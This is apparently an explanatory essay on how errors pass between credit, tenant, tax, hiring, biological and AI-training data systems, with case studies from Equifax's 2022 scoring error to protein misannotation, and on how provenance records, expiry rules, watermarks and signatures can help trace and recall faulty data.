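By then many of the loans had closed, and lenders had sold some of the mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy home loans. These companies charge lenders fees that depend partly on the borrower's score, so the error had affected those fees too.

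Fannie Mae's *Equifax Coding Issue* (2022), a letter to lenders, explained how to correct the affected loans. The corrected score would determine the fee, but the loan's approval would stand even if that score was below the required minimum, and lenders didn't have to reassess the application. This spared borrowers whose scores had been too high from losing their loans, and lenders from having to buy the loans back.

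The arrangement to reprice loans could help only people who had a loan, not applicants whom lenders had refused in March. In a notice about the problem, Equifax advised people to contact their lender if they thought it had affected a decision. But they first had to suspect that their score had been wrong, and in May the industry source said that Equifax wasn't notifying consumers.

Equifax offered to repay lenders that had paid higher fees because of the error. Crabtree (2022), the head of its mortgage business, described the process in a letter of 17 August 2022. Lenders had to explain how they had assessed the error's effects and what they planned to do for borrowers. National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* reports that dozens of lenders and insurers compensated their customers and recovered the cost from Equifax. This compensation reached customers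 through the same companies that had passed on the error, but only where a lender or insurer chose to work out whom it owed.

Equifax also paid modest penalties of $725,000 in a settlement with New York and $485,000 in one with Pennsylvania. It admitted no wrongdoing in either. The Pennsylvania settlement required Equifax to review, before release, code changes that might lower people's scores.

### Four million or 300,000

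The published counts of affected people differ by more than a factor of ten, mainly because they count different things.

| Number of people | What they had in common |
|---|---|
| About 4 million | Equifax sent a third party a changed score, or a changed feature of the kind used to calculate scores |
| Fewer than 300,000 | They were seeking credit, and their score moved by 25 points or more |
| About 76,000 | They lived in New York, and their score fell |
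| About 51,000 | They lived in Pennsylvania and were seeking credit, and their score fell |

The largest figure is the estimated size of the class in a lawsuit against Equifax. The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) defines the class using a 2022 analysis in which Equifax compared the scores it had sent out with the scores its models gave once the date was corrected. A one-point change in either direction is enough to qualify a borrower for the class. Equifax (2022) published the figure of 300,000 in its August statement.

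The state figures suggest a number in between. New York and Pennsylvania have about a tenth of the US population, so if they were typical, about 1.3 million people nationwide had their scores lowered. Pennsylvania's count leaves out an unknown number of "soft" inquiries, which firms make for purposes such as preparing offers and which don't appear on the reports lenders see.

To estimate how many wrong scores led to wrong decisions, we would have to add the share of people near a cut-off to the earlier measure of harm. Nobody has published that share, but it depends heavily on the lender's rules. Suppose the bank where 18% of applicants had wrong scores set interest rates in bands 20 points wide, and its applicants' scores were spread evenly. An error of 8 points would move 40% of the affected people into a different band, or about 7% of all applicants. If the bank instead had one cut-off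 for approval, and scores were spread evenly over 200 points, the same error would change the outcome for 4% of the affected people, or 0.7% of all applicants.

Equifax could calculate how far each score had moved, but it needed the lenders' help to find out which decisions had changed. The company said its initial analysis found only a small number of people who might have received a different decision. That count may be accurate for approvals but leave out many people who paid a slightly higher rate.

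The measure of harm counts only the days until detection, on the assumption that the error stops then. But Equifax kept sending out faulty scores for more than two weeks after it began to investigate. If it sent about the same number each day, roughly three-quarters of them went out in that period. Equifax may not have known the cause on 22 March, but a warning to lenders would have let them delay borderline decisions.

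A federal judge gave the $100 million settlement preliminary approval on 17 August 2026. The final approval hearing is set for 22 January 2027, according to ConsumerAffairs. Equifax denies that it broke the law. Class members can file claims until 28 December 2026. *Equifax $100M Credit Score Error Settlement* (Levine, 2026) estimates payments of $95 to $280 each. That estimate assumes that most of the class won't claim, because even before legal fees are deducted, $100 million would pay $95 to only about a quarter of the class, or $280 to fewer than a tenth.

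Everyone with a valid claim gets the same amount, whether the error lost them a mortgage, moved their score by a point, or raised their score and got them a cheaper loan. The payments are therefore a poor measure of how much harm the error did.

### A terrorism flag in a credit file

Equifax calculated wrong scores from correct files, and TransUnion, another of the three big credit bureaus, wrongly flagged consumers using a correct list from the US Treasury. The list names terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals with whom American businesses generally may not deal. TransUnion sold a product that compared consumers' first and last names with those on the list and put an alert on the credit report of anyone whose name matched.

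When Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car, the dealer's report showed that his name matched those of two people on the list. The dealer recommended that he put the car in his wife's name alone, according to the American Bar Association (2021). JD Supra reports that the alert indicated only that the name matched one in the government's database. This was literally true, but the dealer had to decide what the match implied about Ramirez, and had a strong legal reason to be cautious. A date of birth might have settled the question, but the product didn't compare dates of birth.

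Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. During the seven months at issue, TransUnion sent reports on 1,853 of them to outside businesses. It did not send the other 6,332 people's alerts to any business in that period.

In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only the first group, whose alerts had left the bureau's files, could claim damages for them in federal court. A person must have suffered a concrete harm to sue there. The majority compared a false alert with defamation, which requires that someone other than the victim hear or read the false statement. It reasoned that an alert that stays in the bureau's files harms nobody's reputation, just as an insulting letter harms nobody's reputation if its writer keeps it in a desk drawer.

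The dissenters thought this underestimated the risk. Justice Elena Kagan pointed out that selling credit reports is TransUnion's business, so it was hardly speculative that the company would sell these. There is some support for her view, since 23% of the reports had gone out within seven months and the share would presumably have kept rising.

Both sides had a point about how errors spread. An error does no damage downstream until someone passes it on, but it is then hard to retrieve. Under the ruling, a bureau faces less pressure from damages claims to correct false flags while they are still only in its files, when that is easiest. People can still ask a court to order a correction if the risk of harm is imminent and substantial, as Greenberg Traurig's *No Concrete Harm, No Standing* explains. But few would know about an alert that no business had yet seen.

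The ruling may also have shaped the Equifax settlement, whose class includes only people about whom Equifax reported a wrong score or feature to a third party.

### A credit score inside a tenant score

Mary Louis could not rent an apartment because of her score from SafeRent, a screening company. The main dispute in the lawsuit against SafeRent was over how much a credit history matters when the renter has a housing voucher.

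Suppose the rent is $2,000 a month and a tenant's record suggests a 10% chance of missing a payment. If the tenant owes the full rent, the landlord's expected loss is $200. If a voucher covers 69%, as Louis's did, the tenant owes $620 and the expected loss is $62. The chance of a missed payment may also fall, because voucher holders who lose a job or suffer another hardship can ask to be excused from the minimum rent, as Kelley notes in summarising the complaint. SafeRent's score did not account for the voucher, so it did not distinguish an expected loss of $62 from one of $200.

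The plaintiffs also argued that using credit histories disadvantaged Black and Hispanic renters. They cited median credit scores of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers in October 2021. The "subprime" range included 45.1% of Black consumers and 18.3% of white consumers. If renters resembled consumers in general, a landlord who refused everyone in that range would turn away Black applicants about two and a half times as often as white applicants. SafeRent's score includes other factors, so the actual ratio could be higher or lower.

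SafeRent replied that it wasn't responsible because landlords made the final decision, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. But the management company had told Louis that the screening service denied her tenancy. Louis says she ended up in a more expensive apartment with fewer amenities, in an area with more crime.

In July 2023 the judge held that the federal Fair Housing Act applied to SafeRent, and that the plaintiffs had stated a plausible claim of discrimination. She didn't rule on whether the score discriminated, because the parties settled first. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) allows the lawyers to receive up to $1.1 million of SafeRent's maximum payment of $2.275 million. Only applicants in Massachusetts could claim.

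The ban on recommendations for voucher holders lasts five years and also covers scores. Landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant doesn't have a voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) keeps the case under the court's supervision for the same length of time.

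The certificate brings a fact that the score had left out back into the chain, but only if the landlord asks about vouchers and answers honestly. It doesn't make the score better at predicting whether a voucher holder will pay. The agreement also defines credit scores and tenant-screening scores separately, so a ban on tenant-screening scores doesn't by itself stop a landlord from relying on credit scores.

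### The Dutch fraud register

From 2013 to February 2020, the Dutch tax authority recorded suspected fraud in a database called the *Fraude Signalering Voorziening* (FSV), or fraud-signalling facility. The flags had no expiry date, and nobody checked them. The Dutch Data Protection Authority investigated the database and found that it listed about 270,000 people, including some children.

Entries came from tips, the tax authority's own checks, and requests for information from other public bodies. An inquiry could therefore lead to an entry about a person before anyone had established that they had done anything wrong. The data protection authority found that many entries were incorrect or out of date, and that staff had sometimes treated nationality or appearance as a sign of risk.

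Thousands of employees could look up the entries, and some of the information reached other public bodies. A listing could lead the authority to examine a person's tax return more closely, or to refuse them a payment plan or help with restructuring their debts. A suspicion about one year's tax could therefore leave someone with debts they had no way to manage. They would probably then miss more payments, and the new arrears could seem to confirm the original suspicion.

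In April 2022 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €3.7 million. It found that the register had no legal basis, held information for too long and was poorly secured. The official findings establish that the flags were unreliable and influenced later decisions. It is less clear from them how many people suffered which consequences, because staff often didn't record whether a flag had affected a decision. An official's judgement also can't be rerun without the flag, the way Equifax could rerun its models with the right date.

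### Two hiring lawsuits

The best-known cases in hiring so far consist mostly of allegations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools, and that all of them rejected him. According to his complaint, one rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied.

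In July 2024 a federal judge in California let much of the case go ahead on the theory that Workday might be legally responsible as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she allowed Mobley's age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling found that the software discriminates. Workday denies that it does and says its customers control their own hiring decisions.

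The second ruling does bear on shared errors. The applicants needed something in common to proceed as a group, and the judge accepted Workday's recommendation system as a possible common cause of their rejections, even though they had applied to different employers. To prove their claim, they would still have to show that the system scored older applicants lower and that employers acted on its scores. A long run of rejections doesn't establish either, since 100 employers can each reject the same person independently.

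In January 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold in a California court over access to their scores. They say Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency because it gathers information about applicants and gives employers a score from 0 to 5 for how well each one fits the job. If a court agrees, applicants would gain rights to see and dispute what the company reports about them. Eightfold denies the claims and says it uses information that applicants or employers provide. The plaintiffs don't have to prove that their scores were wrong, and they argue partly that they had no way to find out.

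### Nonsense that models learned

The training-data route has produced fewer lawsuits, but researchers have followed one error along it by tracking the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which names a technique that doesn't exist. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), writing in The Conversation, traced the phrase to scientific papers from the 1950s. The pages had two columns, and the software that digitised them read straight across, joining "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the next.

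Decades later the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" turned up in papers by Iranian scientists. It may have been a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique, since the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By 2025 the phrase had appeared in 22 papers. One publisher issued a correction and another retracted a paper.

To test whether language models had learned the phrase, the researchers gave them passages from the original papers to continue. The older models GPT-2 and BERT didn't produce the phrase, but GPT-3 and several later models often did. The researchers concluded that the most likely source was Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages that developers use for training.

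This evidence establishes fairly well how a scanning error reached a model's output. It is less clear that models then put the phrase into new papers, because translation could explain some of its appearances there. The case is unusually easy to trace because almost nobody would write these words by accident. A wrong date or a false but plausible claim could take the same route and could not be traced this way.

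Errors can spread faster through web search, because a chatbot that looks up pages while it answers can repeat their errors without being retrained. In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by its language model, Grok. In January 2026, The Guardian asked GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest model, more than a dozen questions, and the answers cited Grokipedia nine times. In one answer, the model repeated claims about the historian Richard Evans that the newspaper had already shown to be false.

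The Guardian chose its questions and asked only a few, so the test doesn't show how often this happens. When it asked about some well-known controversies, the model didn't cite the encyclopedia. Citations let a reader see where a claim came from, which isn't possible when a model has absorbed the claim in training. But they can also make one system's unsupported claim look like confirmation from a second source, as copying a fraud flag can.

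### How cases come to light

Errors reach the public record when someone notices them and has a reason to pursue them. Some of Equifax's business customers were losing money, and Ramirez learned of his flag from a car dealer. A renter who is refused without an explanation, or a borrower who gets a slightly worse rate, has much less evidence of an error. Lawsuits are also more likely against large companies and in countries with strong rights to sue, which is one reason so many of these cases are American.

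Published cases also leave out harmless errors. If a downstream system corrects a wrong input, or the error doesn't move a score across a cut-off, nobody complains. Published cases therefore overstate the chance that a passed-on error does serious harm, and probably understate how many errors are passed on. Settlements further limit the evidence, since they usually end a case before a court decides what happened.

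### Could many modest failures add up?

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that many smaller harms from AI could add up to a catastrophe. Discussions of AI catastrophe often focus instead on a single decisive event, such as a very capable system seizing control. On the *accumulative* path she describes, harms such as manipulation, security failures, economic disruption and loss of trust gradually weaken the institutions on which societies depend. Because those institutions are connected, damage to one makes others more fragile. Eventually a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

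The argument depends on errors crossing from one area of life into another, as they did in these cases. A fault in a credit bureau's server changed insurance premiums, and a suspicion about someone's taxes affected whether they could get out of debt. The argument also depends on harms building up faster than people repair them, which best fits the FSV, a system that operated for more than six years. The Equifax error had mostly small effects on scores, and the company removed its cause within weeks, although compensation took much longer and missed many of the people who had been refused.

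The last step, in which the damage spreads to the means of repair, is the hardest to support. In these cases journalists, courts and regulators continued to work, though slowly, and none of them depended on the faulty system to discover the fault. Kasirzadeh could reply that this is to be expected of cases that came to light, since a society that had lost the ability to detect such failures would have few to report. That is a fair point, but it means these cases still don't support the last step. A better test would use cases where the checker depends on the system being checked, as when a landlord judges a tenant score by the credit score used to calculate it.

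## Provenance records: designs and tests

After its 2022 coding error, Equifax had the records to recalculate its own scores, but not to identify which loans had changed. A *provenance* record describes where a piece of data came from and what happened to it. *Lineage* is the set of linked provenance records that show which later data and models depend on an item. A firm with complete lineage could list everything a fault had reached.

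### What a useful record holds

The table shows a record for one invented tenant score.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | A screening firm's report on one applicant |
| System and version | Tenant-score model 3.1 |
| Time | 12 March, 10:42 |
| Confidence | Score of 490, probably within 25 points of the correct one |
| Derived from | Credit score no. 881 (credit model 7.2) and court record no. 102 |

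The version lets the firm limit a recall to scores from the faulty program, and the time shows whether a score was made before or after a repair. From the confidence entry, a landlord with a minimum of 500 would see that this applicant's true score might be above it. The last field is the hardest to fill in because it requires the credit bureau and the court to give their own records stable numbers.

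The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a general model for such records called *PROV-DM* (2013). It has three basic categories. An *entity* is a thing, such as a file, a score or a dataset. An *activity* is something that happens over time, such as a calculation or a training run. An *agent* is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility. Links between them show which entities an activity used and generated, and which entities derive from others. In the example, the credit score, court record and tenant score are entities, the calculation that generated the tenant score from the other two is an activity, and the screening firm is the agent.

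An entity has some fixed aspects, so a credit file before and after a correction can count as two entities. Without that rule, a link to "the applicant's credit file" might lead to a file that no longer contains the error. The model also provides ways to mark an entity as no longer valid and to record who wrote a provenance record and when. W3C calls a named set of provenance records a *bundle*.

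A program can use a record without deriving its result from it. For example, a screening program might open a court record and then ignore it because the birth date doesn't match. A recall that followed every use would include too many scores, while one that followed only derivations would depend on someone having recorded them correctly. PROV lets whoever writes the record decide what counts as a derivation. It also makes most details optional, including times, and has no standard field for confidence, though users can add one. A record can therefore follow the format and still be of little use in a recall.

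### A recall, step by step

Suppose a credit-scoring firm releases version 7.2 of its model on 1 March and discovers on 21 March that it misreads the age of some accounts. The firm searches its records for everything version 7.2 generated and finds 50,000 scores. It marks them invalid, repairs the model and recalculates them from the credit files as they stood on the original dates. Using current files would mix the effect of the repair with ordinary changes in people's credit. The repair changes 5,000 of the scores.

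The firm had sent 30,000 of the scores to a lender, 12,000 to a tenant-screening firm and 8,000 to a data reseller. If the wrong scores are spread evenly, the screening firm has 1,200 wrong credit scores. It needs to recalculate only the tenant scores derived from those, not the ones derived from the other 10,800. It then tells the landlords about the 60 or so recalculated tenant scores that cross a minimum.

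The lender has 3,000 wrong scores and reviews the decisions that used them. It also trained a new default-prediction model on that month's scores, so it lists that model for retraining. It also lists the 4,000 further applicants the model has since assessed. Those assessments are easy to overlook because the applicants' own credit scores came from the repaired version and their files contain no error. The lender can use lineage records to identify what to test. If correcting the training data barely changes the model, it can leave the 4,000 decisions alone.

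The search stops at the reseller, which kept no record of its customers. The scoring firm can identify the 800 people whose wrong scores reached the reseller, but not who bought the scores or how they were used. It could warn those people, but they would have to guess which refusals to question.

PROV's links run from a product back to its ingredients, which makes recalls harder. To find everything made from a faulty item, someone has to search every later record for a mention of it, and the firm that supplied the item can't search other firms' files. That firm needs a list of who received the item, and each recipient needs a list of its own recipients. If each of four firms in a row has a 90% chance of having usable records, independently of the others, a recall has about a 66% chance of getting through all four.

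### Two flags with one ancestor

Provenance records that link each output back to its inputs are well suited to exposing false corroboration, as when two fraud flags are copies of one record. A system could trace both flags to their sources before combining them and, if both came from the same anonymous tip, count the tip once.

A second flag can add evidence even if it shares an ancestor with the first. Two agencies may start from the same tax return, and one of them may also check bank records. The lineage shows the overlap, but someone still has to judge how much the bank records add. Flags with separate ancestors can still share errors. The agencies might hold entirely different data but use the same name-matching software, and so confuse the same pairs of people. The lineage would show this only if it named the software as well as the data.

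### Proteins labelled by resemblance

Biologists have dealt with copied errors for decades. They can read a protein's sequence cheaply, but finding out what the protein does takes laboratory work. Programs therefore copy the label, or *annotation*, from a similar protein that already has one. They can then copy the newly labelled protein's annotation to another protein.

Gilks, Audit and colleagues (2005), in *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases*, warned that copying labels from one protein to another produces chains of misannotation. They extended a 2002 probability model to databases arranged in levels. As an illustration, if a copied label is right for the new protein 95% of the time, and no wrong label becomes right again by chance, a label ten copies away from an experiment has about a 60% chance of being right. Recording the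 number of copies since the last experiment would therefore be valuable.

In *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009) checked the labels on 7,255 sequences from four public databases against 37 families of enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions) whose functions laboratories had already established. In the three databases that relied mostly on automated labels, average error rates ranged from about 5% to 63% across six larger groups of enzymes. In Swiss-Prot, where people review the entries, most families had almost no errors.

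In one of the automated databases, almost none of the sequences deposited in 1993 were mislabelled, compared with about 40% of those deposited in 2005. About 85% of the errors were labels more specific than the evidence supported. For example, a program might correctly recognise the broad group an enzyme belongs to but name the wrong reaction.

Schnoes and colleagues also found signs that errors had been copied. One protein had the wrong label "mandelate racemase", and so did 11 very similar proteins. Over the years, clusters of such errors grew around single early mistakes. But a program that made the same mistake separately on each similar protein would leave much the same pattern. The database didn't record how each protein had got its label, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the errors were copied or made separately.

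When the researchers rechecked 111 of the wrongly labelled sequences, only three had been corrected. The database is partly an archive, in which a label belongs to the scientists who submitted it.

These error rates don't apply to proteins in general, because the study chose groups in which similar enzymes carry out different reactions, which makes copying unusually risky. But in later work on another enzyme class, *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, Rembeza and Engqvist tested 122 representative sequences in the laboratory and inferred that at least 78% of the class might have the wrong label. *Annotating the microbial dark matter with HiFi-NN* ran a newer model on the same class. The model did not predict the recorded label for 86% of the sequences in the database's 2017 version and 90% in the 2019 version. This is weaker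 evidence than a laboratory test, since the model could be wrong.

### Labels that say how a label was made

The Gene Ontology is a standard vocabulary for what genes and their products do. Each annotation has an *evidence code*, which indicates what kind of evidence supports it, such as an experiment, a published statement or an automatic method. According to EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute, more than 99% of annotations in its Gene Ontology database come from automatic methods.

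A code in a provenance record lets a program avoid weak sources, which is one of the few ways such a record can stop an error before it spreads. *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations* estimated that 49% of annotations inferred from a protein's similarity to another were wrong, compared with 13% to 18% of the rest. A program that copied only from the second group would inherit roughly a third as many errors. The paper advised developers to do this and to prefer experimentally verified labels.

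But the broadest distinction, between human and machine, turned out to be a poor guide to reliability. In *Quality of Computationally Inferred Gene Ontology Annotations*, Škunca, Altenhoff and Dessimoz (2012) compared the annotations of 12 well-studied organisms in a database's January 2008 and January 2011 releases. They counted an old annotation as confirmed if a new experiment supported it, and as rejected if an experiment contradicted it or the database had removed it. *Reliability* was the number confirmed divided by the number confirmed or rejected. If experiments confirm six of 100 annotations and contradict one, the database removes three, and the other 90 stay the same, reliability is 6/10, or 0.6.

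Machine-made annotations had an average reliability of 0.52. Annotations that curators had made without direct experimental evidence scored 0.33, largely because the database had removed many mouse annotations over doubts about the papers behind them. Excluding the evidence code that covered those annotations raised the curators' score to 0.58, slightly above the machines'. Many researchers had been ignoring machine-made annotations, and these results suggest that they were discarding a lot of useful data.

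Most annotations are never tested by a new experiment, and a database can remove a correct one, so a reliability of 0.52 does not mean that 48% of the annotations were wrong. Biologists also publish far more evidence that a protein has a function than evidence that it lacks one, which raises the figure. *GOChase-II* reported a less favourable result for machine-made annotations, which were strongly associated with inconsistent entries across 27 databases. But the most common inconsistency was redundancy, and a redundant annotation can still be true.

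Among automatic methods, annotations derived from keywords in the UniProt protein database were considerably more reliable than those from InterPro, which recognises patterns in sequences. A record that named the method would therefore be more useful than one marked only "machine-made". Such details are hard to add later. According to *Local Function Conservation in Sequence and Structure Space*, the annotation project tracked exact origins only for machine-made annotations created after May 2007.

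The evidence code for automatic methods doesn't provide lineage either. According to the Gene Ontology Consortium's *Guide to GO evidence codes*, annotations with this code generally can't be traced to an experiment. But annotations based on the consortium's reconstructions of evolutionary history each link to the experimental annotations they rest on.

### Letting old entries expire

The Gene Ontology Consortium has another defence that doesn't require tracing each copy. Its archived page *Annotation Rule Engine* lists a check that removed all machine-made annotations more than a year old. Its *gorule report* includes a rule that such annotations should be less than a year old and a filter for annotations that cite retracted papers.

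Expiry works here because a program can regenerate the annotations. UniProt's *Electronic Gene Ontology annotations created by transferring manual GO annotations* (2015) describes one such process. Curators write rules from reviewed records, a program applies the rules to unreviewed proteins, and UniProt updates the results regularly. If the curators correct a rule, a later update can replace the wrong labels without anyone having to find each one. But a rule that stays wrong will produce the same errors again, and expiry doesn't affect copies in other databases.

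Flags in the Dutch fraud register had no expiry dates. Requiring the tax authority to renew each flag every year from current evidence would probably have removed some outdated suspicions, but it would have done little good if staff had simply approved the old list.

### Following 123 million records

Goudey, Geard and colleagues came close to testing a recall in *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* (2022). They checked whether each of 123 million bacterial records in GenBank, a large public archive of genetic sequences, named the source of its annotation and whether that source still existed.

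About 73% of the records, or 89 million, had structured information about their sources. A search would stop immediately at the other 34 million or so. About 10% of the 89 million relied on a record that the database had since removed or merged with another. Some of those sources had probably contained no error, since databases also merge duplicates. But the test would miss any source that had changed without disappearing, and many records didn't say which version of the source they had used.

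A misspelling shows how persistent a copied error can be. Researchers traced the word "Putaitve", a misspelling of "Putative", through the descriptions of 99 related proteins. Curators corrected many of the early entries, but Goudey and colleagues still found the word in 83 records in GenBank and 46 in a second database, RefSeq. If a protein's function were recorded wrongly, the error would be harder to find because a spelling checker can't detect it.

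Databases also rarely store the confidence scores that annotation programs often calculate for their labels. Goudey and colleagues tried to reconstruct this confidence for 10.6 million bacterial proteins by comparing each one with the most similar protein for which an experiment had confirmed the same label. For 19% of the proteins, less than 35% of the sequence matched. Those labels aren't necessarily wrong, but letting a program copy them calls for caution.

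These databases have nevertheless supported a great deal of successful biology. Pop, Attwood and colleagues (2025) write in *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* that the errors seem to have had a limited overall effect, because some cancel out and follow-up experiments catch others. Such experiments are expensive, and researchers have done little to measure the errors systematically. Still, a biologist who doubts a label can test the protein, while a landlord has no comparable way to test a tenant score before choosing a tenant.

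### A new model and its old answers

Lineage can also reveal when a model's test isn't independent of its training. In *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025) reviewed one model's predictions for 453 *E. coli* proteins whose functions were supposedly unknown. The model's answer matched the UniProt label for 121 of them. Most of these matches weren't independent confirmation, because 87% of the labels were already in the version of UniProt used to build the model's training data.

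Of the predictions, 166 were correct, 42 were uncertain and 245 (54%) conflicted with existing evidence. Only three of the correct ones added to what UniProt already contained. The model also gave many unrelated proteins the same label. It labelled 12 of them histidine kinases, a common type of enzyme, though none resembled one. The researchers suggest that the model defaults to labels that are frequent in its training data, much as the photograph classifier called every healthcare worker a nurse. If a database accepted such predictions without marking them as predictions, the next model's training data would contain even more proteins labelled as histidine kinases.

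The volume of machine-made data makes marking it more important. Pop and colleagues report that a leading archive of protein structures offers five times as many structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold as supported by experiments. They argue that a record should list the data points that contributed to a prediction, so that the prediction can be withdrawn if one of them proves wrong. They also note that no available tool can identify machine-made biological data from the data alone, so databases have to rely on what submitters report.

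### Missing papers for AI training data

Developers of language models started keeping such records much later. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit AI datasets, traced the origins of more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. Longpre and colleagues reported that popular hosting sites omitted licence information for more than 70% of datasets and had licence error rates above 50%. A licence is one of the easiest things to record, because whoever releases a dataset chooses it, so records of which model wrote which example are unlikely to be better.

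The group's 2024 audit covered nearly 4,000 datasets of text, speech and video. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, yet more than 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried non-commercial restrictions. Those restrictions had been lost between the source and the dataset, just as a mortgage programme's special terms were lost when lenders had no code for them.

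A *watermark* can survive when a separate record gets lost, because it is part of the text. At each word, a secret key marks some of the possible next words as favoured, and the model picks those slightly more often. A reader wouldn't notice, but someone with the key can count the favoured words and find more than chance would explain. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander and colleagues (2024) tested whether a second model trained on such text acquires the same bias. With access to the second model's parameters, they could detect the bias even when only 5% of its training text was watermarked. The probability of so strong a signal arising by chance was below one in 100,000.

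This test can show that a model learned from another model's output, but not which examples it learned from or whether they were wrong. It also needs the watermark key, and it can't detect text from models whose developers don't add watermarks.

Without a watermark, developers have to rely on detectors that analyze the text itself. OpenAI's 2023 detector caught 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. In a collection where 10% of the texts were machine-written, only about a quarter of the texts it flagged would have been machine-written. OpenAI withdrew the detector within months. The same year, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays by non-native English writers. On average, the detectors flagged more than half of the essays as machine-written. A developer who deleted everything flagged would have removed much of those writers' work, as the faulty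 toxicity filters did with some dialects.

Detectors have improved a lot since then. Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that the best commercial detector they tested made almost no errors on medium and long passages. Even so, a filter with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would remove a million pages from a collection of a billion human-written ones. New models may also write in ways that a detector wasn't trained to recognize.

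### Signatures

A digital signature lets people detect later changes to a record. The signer's software computes a *hash*, a short code that changes if any part of the file does, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file is the one that was signed. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool that signs AI models, whose parameters often fill many large files.

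*Atlas* (2025), by Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, extends the idea from finished models to the steps that produce them. It combines signed records of datasets and models, public logs, and special hardware that can confirm which program ran. This makes it harder for a developer to falsely claim that a model was trained on a particular dataset.

Neither system checks whether the data are correct. Equifax could have signed every faulty score it produced in 2022, and all the signatures would have been valid. But if the signed records had included the server and version that produced each score, the faulty scores would have been easier to recall.

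### Banks that had to keep lineage

Large banks have had strong reasons to trace their data. During the 2008 financial crisis, many couldn't quickly add up how much they stood to lose if a particular borrower failed. In January 2013 the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, published principles for risk data known as BCBS 239. The world's most important banks had until January 2016 to comply. In its 2024 guide to compliance, the European Central Bank asks for complete, current lineage for individual data fields, starting where the bank first captures them.

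In November 2023, nearly eight years after the deadline, the committee reported that only two of 31 banks fully complied with all the principles. The principles cover management and reporting as well as lineage, so the other 29 didn't necessarily have poor lineage. Still, these banks have large budgets and regulators who inspect them, and each needed to trace data mainly within its own organisation. A chain from a lender to a bureau, a scoring firm and a landlord crosses several organisations, some of them small.

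The banks' slow progress suggests that the main obstacle is old systems rather than the format of the records. A bank that has grown through mergers may store the same customer under different numbers in a dozen databases. Someone has to match these numbers before the databases can be linked reliably, and a wrong match creates false lineage.

### Where the trail is lost or false

Many records are lost through ordinary copying, such as when someone pastes a paragraph from a labelled dataset into a web page without the label. Suppliers also have commercial reasons to keep their sources secret, as SafeRent did. A supplier could give each source a code number and reveal the names only to an auditor. If two suppliers used the same code for a source, a customer could see that their scores shared it without learning what it was.

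Some entries in provenance records are false. For example, a contractor paid for human labels may use a language model and record the work as human. A signature on that record would prove only who made the claim. Auditors can ask for evidence that is harder to fake, such as the time a worker completed each item, or have someone else relabel a sample.

Privacy limits how much a record should hold. The lineage of a tenant score could reveal a person's debts, court cases and past addresses, as well as every firm that had asked about them. A central database of such records would tempt thieves and could be used for surveillance, and an old flag could do damage just by remaining visible. Firms can reduce the risk by keeping the details themselves and passing on only an opaque number. A recall would then have to travel from firm to firm, and it would stop at any firm that didn't respond.

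Even a complete lineage record can't remove an example's influence from a trained model. The surest method is to delete the example and retrain the model from scratch, which is expensive for a large model. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposed dividing the training data into parts, training a separate model on each part, and combining their answers. With 20 parts, removing one example requires retraining only one of the 20 models.

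Most of that saving disappears in a recall. If a faulty version produced 100 examples scattered at random across 20 parts, almost every part would contain at least one, so nearly all the models would need retraining. Lineage could help if the developer used it beforehand to keep each supplier's data in as few parts as possible. Each model would then train on less varied data, which might make it less accurate.

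Methods that need less computation adjust an existing model to stop it giving the unwanted answers, but the information may remain in the model. Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested several of these methods on language models. With methods also designed to preserve the models' other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge meant to be removed. After the researchers stored the parameters less precisely, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%.

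### Stopping an error or only finding it

Provenance can prevent an error from spreading only when a downstream system checks the record before using the data. A program can then reject a score from a withdrawn version, ignore an expired flag, count two copies as one, or skip a label that is not based on an experiment. Provenance can also protect against subliminal learning by showing a developer which base model the data came from.

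Most faults are discovered after the data have spread. Provenance records then make the faults traceable, which shortens the recall but doesn't help a family that has already lost an apartment. Many failures also remain even when the records are correct. A record can be correct in listing an accurate credit file as the source of a tenant score, even though the score ignores the applicant's voucher. Provenance records also can't supply the missing repayment history of people whom a lender refused, or make a landlord consider more than the score.

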